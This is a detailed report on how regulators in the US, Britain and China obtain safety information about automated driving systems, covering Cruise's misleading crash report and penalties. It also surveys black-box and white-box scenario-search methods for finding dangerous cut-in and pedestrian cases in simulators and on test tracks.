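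At the time, NHTSA's crash-reporting order required a first written report within a day and an update after ten days. Cruise described the crash in both but left out the dragging, an omission that connection problems could not explain.

The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The financial penalties came later and were modest:

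| Authority | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Settlement, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order with extra reporting duties, September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| US Department of Justice | Cruise admitted filing a false report, and prosecutors deferred the case, November 2024 | $500,000 |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the loss of the permits must have done far more damage than the fines. NHTSA does not issue a permit of this kind, so it has none to withdraw.

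The Cruise case is strong evidence against relying on a company's own summary of a crash. Cruise's summary was misleading even though the company had a complete recording and several regulators were asking about the same crash. Once officials had the recording, they could establish what happened. This case involves only one company, however, and doesn't show how many similar cases went undetected. The current federal order still lets companies write their own account of a crash, now within five days instead of one, and doesn't require them to attach the video, so NHTSA has to ask for it.

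A rewrite of the California DMV's rules, first published in April 2025, would require a safety case and more frequent reports of system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles. Reports of hard braking would cover some of the near misses that the federal order leaves out.

### Britain: prison for false safety information

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British government must authorise a vehicle, in addition to type approval, before it may drive itself on public roads. The government must set safety principles intended to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

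The authorisation can require the company to collect data and share it with the regulator. The regulator can also send a notice demanding information or requiring staff to attend an interview, and with a warrant it can search the company's premises. The Act doesn't specifically mention source code or network weights, but these powers are broad enough that the regulator could at least try to obtain them.

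Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. They can examine vehicles and demand evidence. Engineers may speak more openly to an inspector whose job is not to punish them, and the inspectors can publish lessons that apply to other companies' systems. The United States also has an independent crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, but it covers all transport and chooses which road crashes to investigate.

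The Act's toughest provisions concern dishonesty. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information. It must also name an individual responsible for the information it supplies, who can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured somebody. A defendant who took reasonable precautions has a defence. Cruise's reports would probably have fallen under the basic offence, because the company misled regulators after the injury.

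A personal risk of prison should make the named individual insist on seeing the full video before signing. It could also make companies send the regulator everything they have, making the important parts hard to find. The actual effect is not yet known because the scheme is not fully in force. It still needs detailed regulations, and in June 2025 the government expected to complete it in the second half of 2027. The government brought forward the permits for taxi- and bus-like services so that pilot services without a safety driver could start from spring 2026. Other trials rely on a code of practice, which asks for a safety case but isn't backed by these offences.

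### China: more of the test written down

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which car models may go on sale, after designated laboratories have tested them. In December 2025 it approved the first two models with an ADS for private cars. One could drive itself only in Chongqing traffic jams, at up to 50 km/h, and the other only on certain roads in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h.

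China is replacing such case-by-case decisions with mandatory national standards. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft standard for driver assistance systems that was to apply to new models from January 2027. It sets separate requirements for systems that keep to one lane, those that change lanes and those that follow a navigation route, and it requires track tests, road tests and a document review to check them. UN Regulation 171 uses the same three methods but leaves more of the detail to the authority.

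In January 2026, China told the UN working party that its national rule for ADS builds on the draft of GTR 26, with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs. By China's account, then, its tests are more detailed than the UN's, which is unsurprising because GTR 26 sets no numerical performance limits. But an authority learns more about the software from a more detailed test only if the details include harder situations.

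China also requires more detailed logs. Since January 2026, new models with an ADS have had to carry a data recorder under a mandatory standard. The recorder must store time-stamped events, such as a request to take over, and driving data from the period around a collision. Investigators could use the driving data to see a half-second delay that the EU's log would not show. Makers must also register software updates with the authorities before sending them to cars.

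An applicant that submits false material can lose the right to reapply for a year, or for three years if it obtained the permission by deception. After sale, a maker that does not cooperate with a defect investigation faces a fine of 500,000 to 1 million yuan (at most about $140,000). The fine for concealing a defect is 1 to 10 per cent of the value of the affected cars, or 20 to 200 million yuan for 10,000 cars worth 200,000 yuan each. A company with a serious defect to hide might therefore pay less for obstructing the investigation than for being caught concealing the defect, though the authorities can also revoke its permission in serious cases.

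### What would GTR 26 change in the United States?

If the United States adopted GTR 26 as binding law, an assessor could audit a manufacturer's safety management and read its safety case without waiting for crashes. Manufacturers could still certify their own vehicles, so adopting the regulation would not by itself let NHTSA block a vehicle from being sold.

The American delegation praised the text in January 2026, but each country decides through its own process whether to adopt a global UN regulation. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy this one into its rules. A safety case is a matter of judgement, which fits poorly with the US legal requirement for objective standards.

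NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. It plans to take comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Because the guidance is voluntary, NHTSA would gain access mainly to companies already willing to give it. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated driving systems and replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework. Depending on the final wording, that could also weaken the permit system California used to stop Cruise.

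The table compares what each country's authorities can obtain. The British column describes the Act as it will work when fully in force.

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | No federal test of ADS driving before sale; NHTSA can test cars afterwards | Tests for type approval and authorisation | Track and road tests before sale |
| Grey-box access | Logs and video on demand after sale | Data-sharing duties; inspectors can obtain evidence after incidents | Mandatory recorder with data from around a collision |
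| White-box access | No routine access; NHTSA has asked Tesla for software logic and training samples | Not specified, but information powers are broad | No routine access known |
| Documentary access | Crash reports and answers to NHTSA after sale; California reviews documents before issuing a permit | Before and after authorisation, including staff interviews | Document review before sale; update filings and defect investigations after |
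| Penalty for withholding | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million; prosecution for false reports | Fines, and up to 2 years in prison, or 14 if death or serious injury results | Refusal or loss of permission; fines of up to 10 per cent of the cars' value for concealing a defect |

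## How can a tester find dangerous scenarios without seeing inside?

An authority or rating body that can observe only what a car does must still choose which situations to test. Black-box search uses the results of earlier runs to make that choice. A search usually takes hundreds of runs, but a test track allows only a few dozen a day, so most searches take place in a simulator. The tester then has to check whether the real car fails in the same situations.

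### The search loop

The tester starts with a logical scenario, such as a cut-in with a range for each speed and distance, and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one value for each quantity, which gives a concrete scenario.
2. Run the driving stack in that scenario.
3. Score how near the run came to a crash.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next case.

The score is usually the smallest distance between the cars during the run, or the smallest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A simple pass or fail would be a poor guide, because nearly all runs pass and the result doesn't distinguish between them. With a distance, the tester can see that a run with one metre to spare came closer to a collision than a run with ten.

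Testers can also score scenarios on things other than crashes, such as traffic violations. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn traffic laws into constraints, then searched for situations in which the driving system broke them. Their search triggered all ten types of violation they were looking for, compared with nine for the best earlier method and no more than three for the others.

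The maker does not have to hand over its software for such a search. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) points out that the search program needs only one number from each run. An authority could therefore choose the cases, and the maker could run them on its own computers and send back the scores. The authority would have to trust that the maker had used the same software as in its cars, but it could check this by repeating a random sample of the cases on a track, as Euro NCAP does to check simulated results.

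### Which cut-in crashes count

Before searching, the tester has to decide which crashes would be the system's fault. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives a formula for cut-ins by a slower car. An automated lane keeping system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is greater than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

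The first part of the formula is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at a constant 6 metres per second every second. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before it brakes fully. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The tested car uses up 3.5 metres of that gap during the delay and the other 8.3 metres while braking.

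The tester must build the formula's conditions into the search. The measurement applies when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that, and the car must keep its forward speed. Without these limits, a search could return crashes in which the other car swerved in and braked at once, which the formula does not cover.

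The European Commission's limit of 1.18 seconds for driverless vehicles is slightly stricter, because it applies at a closing speed of 40 km/h, for which Regulation 157 gives 1.28 seconds. Regulation 157 also generally requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can. A crash at 11 metres may therefore still be worth questioning, but a crash above 11.8 metres is a clear failure.

Suppose that a car reacts to most cut-ins after 0.35 seconds and brakes as the formula assumes. When the other car drifts over slowly, however, it takes 0.9 seconds, perhaps because the software waits to be sure that the other car is changing lanes. The tester does not know this. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a search might go as follows:

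| Run | Gap at lane entry | Sideways speed of the other car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 m | 1.5 m/s | No contact, 13.2 m left |
| 2 | 25 m | 0.5 m/s | No contact, 7.7 m left |
| 3 | 18 m | 0.5 m/s | No contact, 0.7 m left |
| 4 | 15 m | 0.5 m/s | Collision at 19 km/h |

The car passed the first two runs, but it had 5.5 metres less to spare in the second. The tester therefore kept the slow drift and shortened the gap. The crash in the fourth run happened at a gap of 15 metres, well above the limit of 11.8, so it counts against the system. A tester who had shortened the gap without changing the sideways speed would have found no crash above the limit and passed the car.

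### Why not test every combination?

A tester could instead divide each range into steps and run every combination. With 20 values for each of three quantities, there are 8,000 cases, which would take about 333 afternoons at 24 runs an afternoon.

These track figures are realistic. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues needed about eight people and four hours to set up one pedestrian scenario at a Californian test site, then another four hours for around 25 runs. At 25 runs per eight-hour day, 8,000 cases would take about 320 days, which is more than a working year.

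A simulator is much faster. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), simulating a cut-in with detailed physics and sensors took about 28 seconds on average, so one computer could finish the 8,000 cases in 63 hours. But adding a fourth quantity with 20 values would extend this to 53 days, and a fifth to almost three years, so the tester still has to choose which cases to run.

### Four ways to choose the next case

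Random sampling does not use the earlier scores. The tester draws each value at random, either evenly from its range or in proportion to how often it occurs in traffic. The method is simple and can run on many computers at once, but it is slow to find rare failures. If 2 per cent of cases are dangerous, there is a 62 per cent chance that 24 random runs will find none.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores. For each untested case, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The tester next runs a case that looks dangerous or whose prediction is very uncertain. In the cut-in example, the model would soon predict trouble for slow drifts with short gaps, but the tester would still occasionally run a sideways speed that nobody had tried. The method learns a lot from each run, so it suits a track. It works less well with dozens of quantities,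 because there are then too few runs to fit the model well.

Evolutionary search runs a group of scenarios, keeps those with the most dangerous scores, then combines their values and makes small random changes to produce the next group. One scenario might have a short gap and a fast lane change, and another a long gap and a slow drift. Combining them could produce a scenario with a short gap and a slow drift, which is the dangerous combination in the example. This method needs no statistical model, but it usually needs hundreds of runs.

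In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the other road users step by step during the run. It earns a reward for bringing the tested car closer to a crash and a penalty for unlikely behaviour. Over many runs, it learns a sequence of moves that causes a crash without very unlikely behaviour. For example, it can learn to make a car begin a lane change, hesitate and then complete it. The tester needs a simulator that can be controlled at every step, so the method is hard to use on a track. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error technique behind adaptive stress testing, can work from the observed positions and speeds of the cars. It therefore does not always need a white-box model of the system, which Norden and colleagues say is a requirement of methods that look for the most likely failure.

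*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers many more variants. The choice among them depends mainly on how many resources each run uses and how many quantities the tester wants to vary.

### An early test of openpilot

In 2019, Norden and colleagues published what they called the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. They tested openpilot, Comma AI's driver assistance system for motorways, which was then in more than 4,500 cars. Much of its source code was public, but the company distributed the neural networks only in compiled form for its own camera device. The team had to adapt the software to ordinary computers, feed it simulated camera images and synchronise its clock with the simulator. Their search treated openpilot as a black box, but they could hardly have set it up for a system whose maker kept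 everything secret and did not cooperate.

Each simulation put six cars on a kilometre of motorway for up to ten seconds, with openpilot driving one of them. The team varied the weather and the other cars' starting positions, speeds and behaviour. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and very near misses.

Their search began with 450 random cases, discarded the safest, replaced them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones, and repeated this until it reached failures. The team used the rarity of each step to estimate that openpilot would fail in ordinary simulated traffic about once in 10,000 runs, or once in 1,250 miles. They checked this estimate against roughly 160,000 random simulations, which at that rate would contain only about 16 failures. A second program, trained on the failures from the search, produced such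 cases about a thousand times as often as random sampling did. Random sampling was more efficient for milder events, with a time to collision above 0.8 seconds.

The failures fell into four groups, defined by whether the camera faced direct sun or heavy rain and whether the speed difference between the cars was small or large. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of this estimate, and the car accelerated into the one ahead. Testing either part alone would not have revealed the problem. The search was black-box, but the team learned the cause from openpilot's internal debugging display.

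The study is evidence that a small outside team can find repeatable failures in a commercial product without using the product's code to guide the search. The failure rate does not measure how often openpilot fails on real roads. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used to detect vehicles ahead, and the team did not model the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

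### Cheap simulators and repeated failures

Sorokin and colleagues used evolutionary search on two open research stacks. One of them, Autoware Mini, also drives a test car at the University of Tartu in Estonia. In the cut-in scenario for Autoware Mini, the search varied the car's speed, the distance at which the other car began to cut in, the duration of the manoeuvre and the speed difference. The search ran for 2.5 hours with groups of 15 scenarios, and a scenario counted as a failure when the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds.

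The team compared a detailed simulator with a simple one that takes about half as long and gives the software the exact position of every obstacle. They also tested two ways of saving time. In the first, a learned model predicted the score, and the detailed simulator ran only the doubtful cases. In the second, which the team developed, a learned model predicted whether the two simulators would agree, and the simple one ran only the cases where agreement was likely. The table gives averages over six searches.

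| Method | Cases evaluated | Failures confirmed in the detailed simulator | Share of known failure types found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 613 | 0 | 0% |
| Detailed simulator | 320 | 129 | 83% |
| Detailed simulator with predicted scores | 825 | 88 | 17% |
| Both simulators, chosen case by case | 305 | 177 | 100% |

The simple simulator evaluated almost twice as many cases as the detailed one but found no failures. A fast search can therefore run for hours and still miss every failure in a system that has many. When a maker submits a search that found no failures, the authority should ask which simulator the search used before asking how many cases it covered.

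The number of failures can also mislead, because many of them may be of the same kind. In a second scenario, with a pedestrian crossing the road, the method with predicted scores found 164 failures on average, and the detailed simulator alone found 76. But the 164 covered only 11 per cent of the known failure types, while the 76 covered 60 per cent. The method with predicted scores had apparently kept finding the same weakness. Testers can reduce this repetition by making the search give credit for new kinds of failure, and they should report the number of kinds as well as the total.

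The combined method performed best, finding 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone across all three scenarios in the study. It still made errors. When the team took a sample of pedestrian cases that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent failed.

### Crashes that a careful driver would avoid

A time to collision below 0.5 seconds shows that a situation was dangerous, but not that the car could have prevented it. A search program rewarded for every crash tends to find crashes the tested car couldn't have prevented, because the easiest solution is often to steer another car into it at the last moment.

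In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore replay each simulated crash. The other car follows the same path as before, but Regulation 157's model of a careful and competent driver controls the tested car's speed. The crash counts against the driving system only if the model avoids it.

By this standard, many crashes from earlier search methods were useless as evidence. The careful-driver model could avoid only 7.3 per cent of the crashes produced by a method called STRIVE and 44.8 per cent of those produced by another, SafeSim. STRIVE's attacking cars also exceeded plausible limits on braking, acceleration or cornering 36 per cent of the time. The team's own method, CARS, first learns from recorded traffic how cars move, then learns by trial and error to cause crashes. The careful-driver model could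 avoid 88.7 per cent of these crashes, and the attacking cars almost never moved implausibly. CARS did better partly because the team designed it to produce avoidable crashes, while the older methods had a different aim.

The result depends on which model of a careful driver the tester uses. A Japanese model avoided 79.7 per cent of the CARS crashes, and a third model, based on formal safety distances, avoided 97.1 per cent. In 73.8 per cent of the crashes, all three models avoided the collision. On roundabouts, the Regulation 157 model avoided only 57.5 per cent, at least partly because it can brake but not steer. An authority should choose its model before testing begins, or it will have to argue with the maker about each crash.

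*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) includes steering. For each attack, it calculates whether the tested car had any drivable path that would have kept it four metres clear of the attacker after a one-second reaction time. It rejected 15 per cent of its attacks because no such path existed. Many human drivers pass closer than four metres without danger, so this test may also reject some situations that a good system should handle.

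An avoidable crash can still be extremely unlikely. Norden and colleagues argue that testers should prioritize more common failures, and they weight each case by its probability in normal traffic. That makes sense for a developer deciding what to repair first. An authority has more reason to care about rare failures too, because a situation that one driver meets once in a lifetime will occur every day in a large fleet.

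### Searching on a stand-in

An outside tester who cannot run the proprietary driving system in a simulator can search for dangerous scenarios on a surrogate, a different driving system that is freely available, and then try those scenarios on the real car. This works only if the two systems fail in similar situations.

There is some evidence that scenes that make a surrogate fail also make other models fail. *Challenger* (2025) tested four end-to-end driving models, using each in turn as the surrogate. It kept the scenes in which the surrogate failed at least once and ran them on the other three models. A substantial portion caused those models to fail too. But a single collision among several attempts was enough to count as a failure, and some of these scenes may simply be hard for any driving system. In that case the surrogate helped the tester find difficult traffic, which is useful,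 but revealed little about the individual model.

Xiao and colleagues changed the tested planner without retraining the attacking cars. The share of crashes that were avoidable fell only slightly, from 88.7 per cent to 87.8 per cent with one new planner and 86.0 per cent with another. These figures do not measure how often the new planners crashed. The method therefore works on more than one planner, but because the attacking cars responded to whichever planner they faced, the result is weaker evidence that a fixed scenario found on one planner will cause another to crash.

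The least encouraging result comes from Seyam and colleagues, a group from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz. They generated 50 dangerous scenes against each of two planners, then used the scenes for training. After DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes made against it, its collision rate in a simulated benchmark fell by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent. Training on the scenes made against the other planner, SparseDrive, lowered the rate by only 6.7 points. This measures how useful the scenes were for training, not how many crashes they caused, but it suggests that each planner has many weaknesses of its own.

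The group built its surrogate around a copy of the planner's own decision-making part, so an outsider could not have made it. They used a surrogate because producing realistic video for a single scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. They estimated that a search using the real planner, without gradients, would need about 4,300 graphics-processor hours, whereas their search needed 30. An outsider testing a camera-based system in realistic video would need something like 4,300 hours.

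Manipulated images that mislead one driving system transfer to others less well than other kinds of dangerous scenarios do. For each of four planners, *Off the Rails* (2026) created patterns that mislead the planner when added to its camera images, then tested them on the other three. Across these 12 pairings, the patterns had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture and some effect on those from the same family. This is probably because a tight cut-in leaves any car little time to react, while a pattern of pixels exploits the particular weights of one network.

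A tester can therefore reasonably use a surrogate to choose a shortlist of scenarios for the track. If the real car fails any of them, the tester has found a weakness in it. The tester learns much less if the car passes, because it may have weaknesses that the shortlist doesn't cover. A production stack with its own sensors and training data may also differ more from these research planners than the planners differ from each other.

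### From the simulator to the road

Even with the right software, failures may occur in the simulator but not on the road, or the reverse. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The results matched in 78.5 per cent of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for the other stack, but most of these matches were scenarios in which nothing went wrong. Only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios produced a failure in both simulators. When the results differed, the simple simulator had usually missed a failure.

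Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with track tests of a full-size car, a Lincoln running the open-source Apollo driving software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, hesitated and went on. The team simulated 1,294 random variations, of which about 2 per cent were unsafe, and tested seven cases on the track. Two had been unsafe in the simulator, three narrowly safe and two clearly safe.

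The car was unsafe in five of the eight runs of the two unsafe cases, including one in which it hit the dummy. It was safe in 14 of the 15 other runs. This is a good result for the tester, since eight random runs would probably have found no unsafe behaviour if the simulated rate of 2 per cent also held on the track. Still, the sample is small and covers only one scenario, and results for the same case could vary widely between runs. In one narrowly safe case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, measured from the centre of the car. Part of this variation came from the equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

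The one unsafe run among the supposedly safe cases was a very near miss. The car came within 1.94 metres, whereas the simulator had predicted 5.85. The team would have missed this if they had track-tested only the simulated failures. Testers should therefore include near misses from the simulator in their shortlist and repeat each case several times.

According to more recent evidence, perception is the main problem. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the same tests in a simulator. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed.

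| System and course | Real car | Simulator | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult course, the simulator would have led a tester to reject the end-to-end system, which drove the real course without a fault, and to accept the modular one, which failed half of its real runs. When the team gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so its perception had caused the failures. When the team fed simulated images to the real car, the end-to-end system still failed every run on the difficult course, even though the car's movements were now real.

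The tests used a model car in a laboratory, where conditions are very different from a motorway, and included few runs. But mixed reality looks promising for authorities, because a car can brake for a virtual pedestrian without endangering anyone. Testers need to insert virtual objects into the car's sensor data, which is grey-box access and would usually require the maker's help on a production car.

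In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes). They warn that making simulated images or movements more realistic does not by itself show that a test will give the same result in a simulator as in a real car.

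The test engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, judge a simulator by its purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and reflections are expensive or difficult to reproduce.

In the cut-in example, even a simple simulator could reveal the late reaction to a slow drift if the planning software caused it by waiting too long. If the camera software was slow to notice the movement, a simulator with perfect perception would hide the delay, as can happen in Euro NCAP's virtual tests, and the search would move on to other cases.

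## What does access to the inside of the stack add?

In the cut-in example, a black-box search can show that the car usually reacts after 0.35 seconds but takes 0.9 seconds when the other car drifts over slowly. The tester still doesn't know whether the camera software or the planning software causes the delay. An authority judging a repair needs to know which, so the maker has to give it access to more of the stack.

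### Logs and detected objects

From the car's logs, the tester could tell whether the stack reported the sideways movement late, or reported it promptly and then waited before acting on it. The tester can check this for runs already driven, so it takes little work once the maker has agreed to share the logs.

Seyam and colleagues made this kind of comparison for two end-to-end planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, in simulated near-collisions. They counted the other vehicle as detected if it appeared in the planner's own detections at least half of the time while it was 5 to 35 metres away. DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8 per cent, although an outside observer could easily have blamed the cameras. DiffusionDrive crashed in half of the runs with a vehicle approaching from the side, even though it detected those vehicles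 more reliably than stationary or oncoming ones.

The result depends only a little on how detection is defined. When the group required detection 70 per cent of the time, DiffusionDrive's figure fell to 89.3 per cent. But a vehicle whose speed the planner misjudged would presumably still count as detected, so perception may have caused some of these crashes. In the model-car tests described earlier, the modular system failed because of its perception. Testers therefore can't assume that the same part of the stack usually causes failures.

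The planned path is also useful to testers. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) describes a program that uses it to generate traffic that endangers a particular planner. For a very simple planner that only keeps its speed, collisions that were the planner's own fault rose from 8 per cent of scenes in recorded traffic to 17 per cent in generated traffic, while other collisions fell from 10 to 6 per cent. The tester therefore got more of the crashes that count as evidence. But all the planners tested were much simpler than a production stack.

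### Causing faults on purpose

Logs cover only what happened in the tester's runs. Fault injection also lets the tester deliberately make one part of the stack fail and see how the rest responds.

The EU rules already let testers cover a sensor, cut its connection or send false signals to a unit. Researchers go further with the test rig in *FaultGene* (2026), which can delay sensor data, simulate a sensor that has shifted out of position, and flip single bits in the processor or graphics chip while the stack is running. Small faults like these can matter. For example, at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, camera data that arrive 0.2 seconds late make the other car appear 2 metres further away than it is.

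Fault injection can also test a backup system separately from the driving network whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records the network's commands on a clear road and replays them with an obstacle in the way, as if the network had missed it. If the car stops, the backup must have stopped it. A tester with black-box access can see the car stop but can't tell whether the network or the backup braked.

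To do this, the tester needs a point in the software where they can replace one part's output. In the cut-in example, the tester could give the planning software an immediate and correct report of the slow drift. If the car still took 0.9 seconds, the planning software would be at fault. Few makers give outsiders this access, so much of the research uses Apollo, the open-source driving stack of the Chinese company Baidu. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used Apollo to study camera and laser scanner faults, and notes that the three other leading industrial developers have not released their systems.

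### The real stack in a simulator

A tester who can run the stack on a computer can try far more situations than on a track. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) changed the path of one vehicle in recorded traffic. It altered the laser scans to match, including the areas the vehicle now hid from view, and ran a complete driving system on the result. A search program scored the system's planned path and chose the next change.

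The study produced more than 4,000 dangerous scenes. The most efficient search method needed about 75 runs per scene, which took less than four minutes of computing. A track team would need three afternoons to do the same number of runs.

The study also shows how much less effective a search for dangerous scenes is when the tester runs it on a different system from the one being tested. Wang and colleagues searched on each of four systems, then tried the scenes they found on all four. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision.

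| Scenes found by searching on | Tried on IL | Tried on NMP | Tried on PLT | Tried on P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (original scenes) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

P3 crashed in 32 per cent of the scenes found by searching on P3 itself, but in only 14 per cent of those found on the best surrogate, NMP. The scenes found on IL, a simple network that imitates human driving, were easier for P3 than the original traffic, so a tester who relied on them would have got a falsely reassuring result.

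The collision rates are probably too high, because each system planned its path once and then followed it for five seconds without reacting to anything new. A real car would replan many times in that period. The comparison between systems is still useful because they all had this limitation.

### What a gradient saves

A search program that receives only scores has to try changes to find which ones make a scenario more dangerous. A gradient gives this information for every quantity at once.

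Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, simulated 20 seconds of traffic in 80 steps. At each step, every surrounding car has one value for steering and one for acceleration, so two cars have 2 × 80 × 2 = 320 values. The search tries to reduce a cost C, based mainly on the average distance between the tested car and the nearest other car. Without gradients, the tester can estimate the effect of one value by changing it by a small amount h and running the scenario again:

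effect of the value ≈ (C after the change − C before the change) ÷ h

This takes one run of the original scenario plus one for each of the 320 values, or 321 runs, before the search can take its first step. With gradients, the computer gets all 320 effects by running the scenario forwards once and working backwards through the calculation once. A simulated run with two other cars took about 1.35 seconds, so 321 runs would take more than seven minutes. A complete step of the KING method took 1.88 seconds.

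The practical advantage is much smaller, because good black-box methods don't estimate every effect before they move on. Hanselmann and colleagues gave each method three minutes per scene and counted how often it made the tested car crash while the other cars stayed on the road and avoided each other:

| Search method | Gradients needed | Scenes with a crash | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | None | 66.7% | 1.38 s |
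| Best evolutionary search | None | 68.3% | 1.40 s |
| KING | Through the movement of the other cars | 82.5% | 1.90 s |
| KING with full gradients | Also through the tested planner and its simulated view | 75.8% | 3.27 s |

The best method, KING, did not use gradients from the tested planner. If another car steers slightly further left, its distance from the tested car changes because it has moved, and changes again when the tested car reacts. KING calculates only the first effect, which requires a simple model of how cars move. A version that also calculated the reaction took longer per step and caused fewer crashes in three minutes.

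A tester who can run the stack in a simulator could therefore get much of the benefit of gradients without seeing its weights. KING also made a planner with a camera and a laser scanner crash in at least 80 per cent of scenes, although the simulator provided no gradients through its images. About a fifth of all scenes had no safe way out, so not every crash was the planner's fault. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that gradients through the planner will matter more as planners become harder to defeat, and today's planners are several years newer than the ones they tested.

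*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to use gradients without access to the planner's internals. Its method, STRIVE, includes a learned traffic model that also imitates the tested planner. At each step, the real planner drives through the scenario and the program adjusts the imitation to match. The program then uses gradients through the imitation to work out how to move the other cars.

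The three methods need different parts of the stack, but none needs its weights:

| Method | What the tester feeds in | What the tester reads out | Source of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | Simulated laser scans | Planned path | None |
| STRIVE | Exact positions of other road users, and a map | Path driven by the planner | Learned imitation of the planner |
| KING | Simulated sensor data or an overhead view | Position of the tested car | Model of how the other cars move |

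STRIVE bypasses perception, so it cannot find crashes caused by the camera missing something. It also needs a stack that accepts a list of objects instead of images, and some end-to-end systems do not accept such a list.

### Gradients through the planner itself

Seyam and colleagues used the planners' own weights. They copied the part of each planner that decides where to drive, and trained a small network to translate the true positions of vehicles into the internal values that this part takes as input. Their search then followed gradients through the copy.

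To see what this access was worth, they trained each planner on 50 scenes from different sources and measured how often it crashed afterwards:

| Source of the 50 scenes | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Search using the other planner's weights | 15.7% | 30.8% |
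| Search using the planner's own weights | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Scenes that anyone could have scripted produced about two-thirds of the improvement for SparseDrive but less than a fifth for DiffusionDrive. Part of the difference came from the driving examples that accompanied the scenes. When the group paired the scripted scenes with its own, better examples of how to escape, DiffusionDrive's rate fell to 30.8 per cent, which still left a gap of more than 11 points.

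The search also showed some of each planner's weaknesses. Most successful attacks on DiffusionDrive were cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking. An authority could use such results to choose which scenarios to test on a track. But even with the weights, the search would have missed many weaknesses, because the copies predicted only 54 to 57 per cent of the real planners' collisions on recorded driving data.

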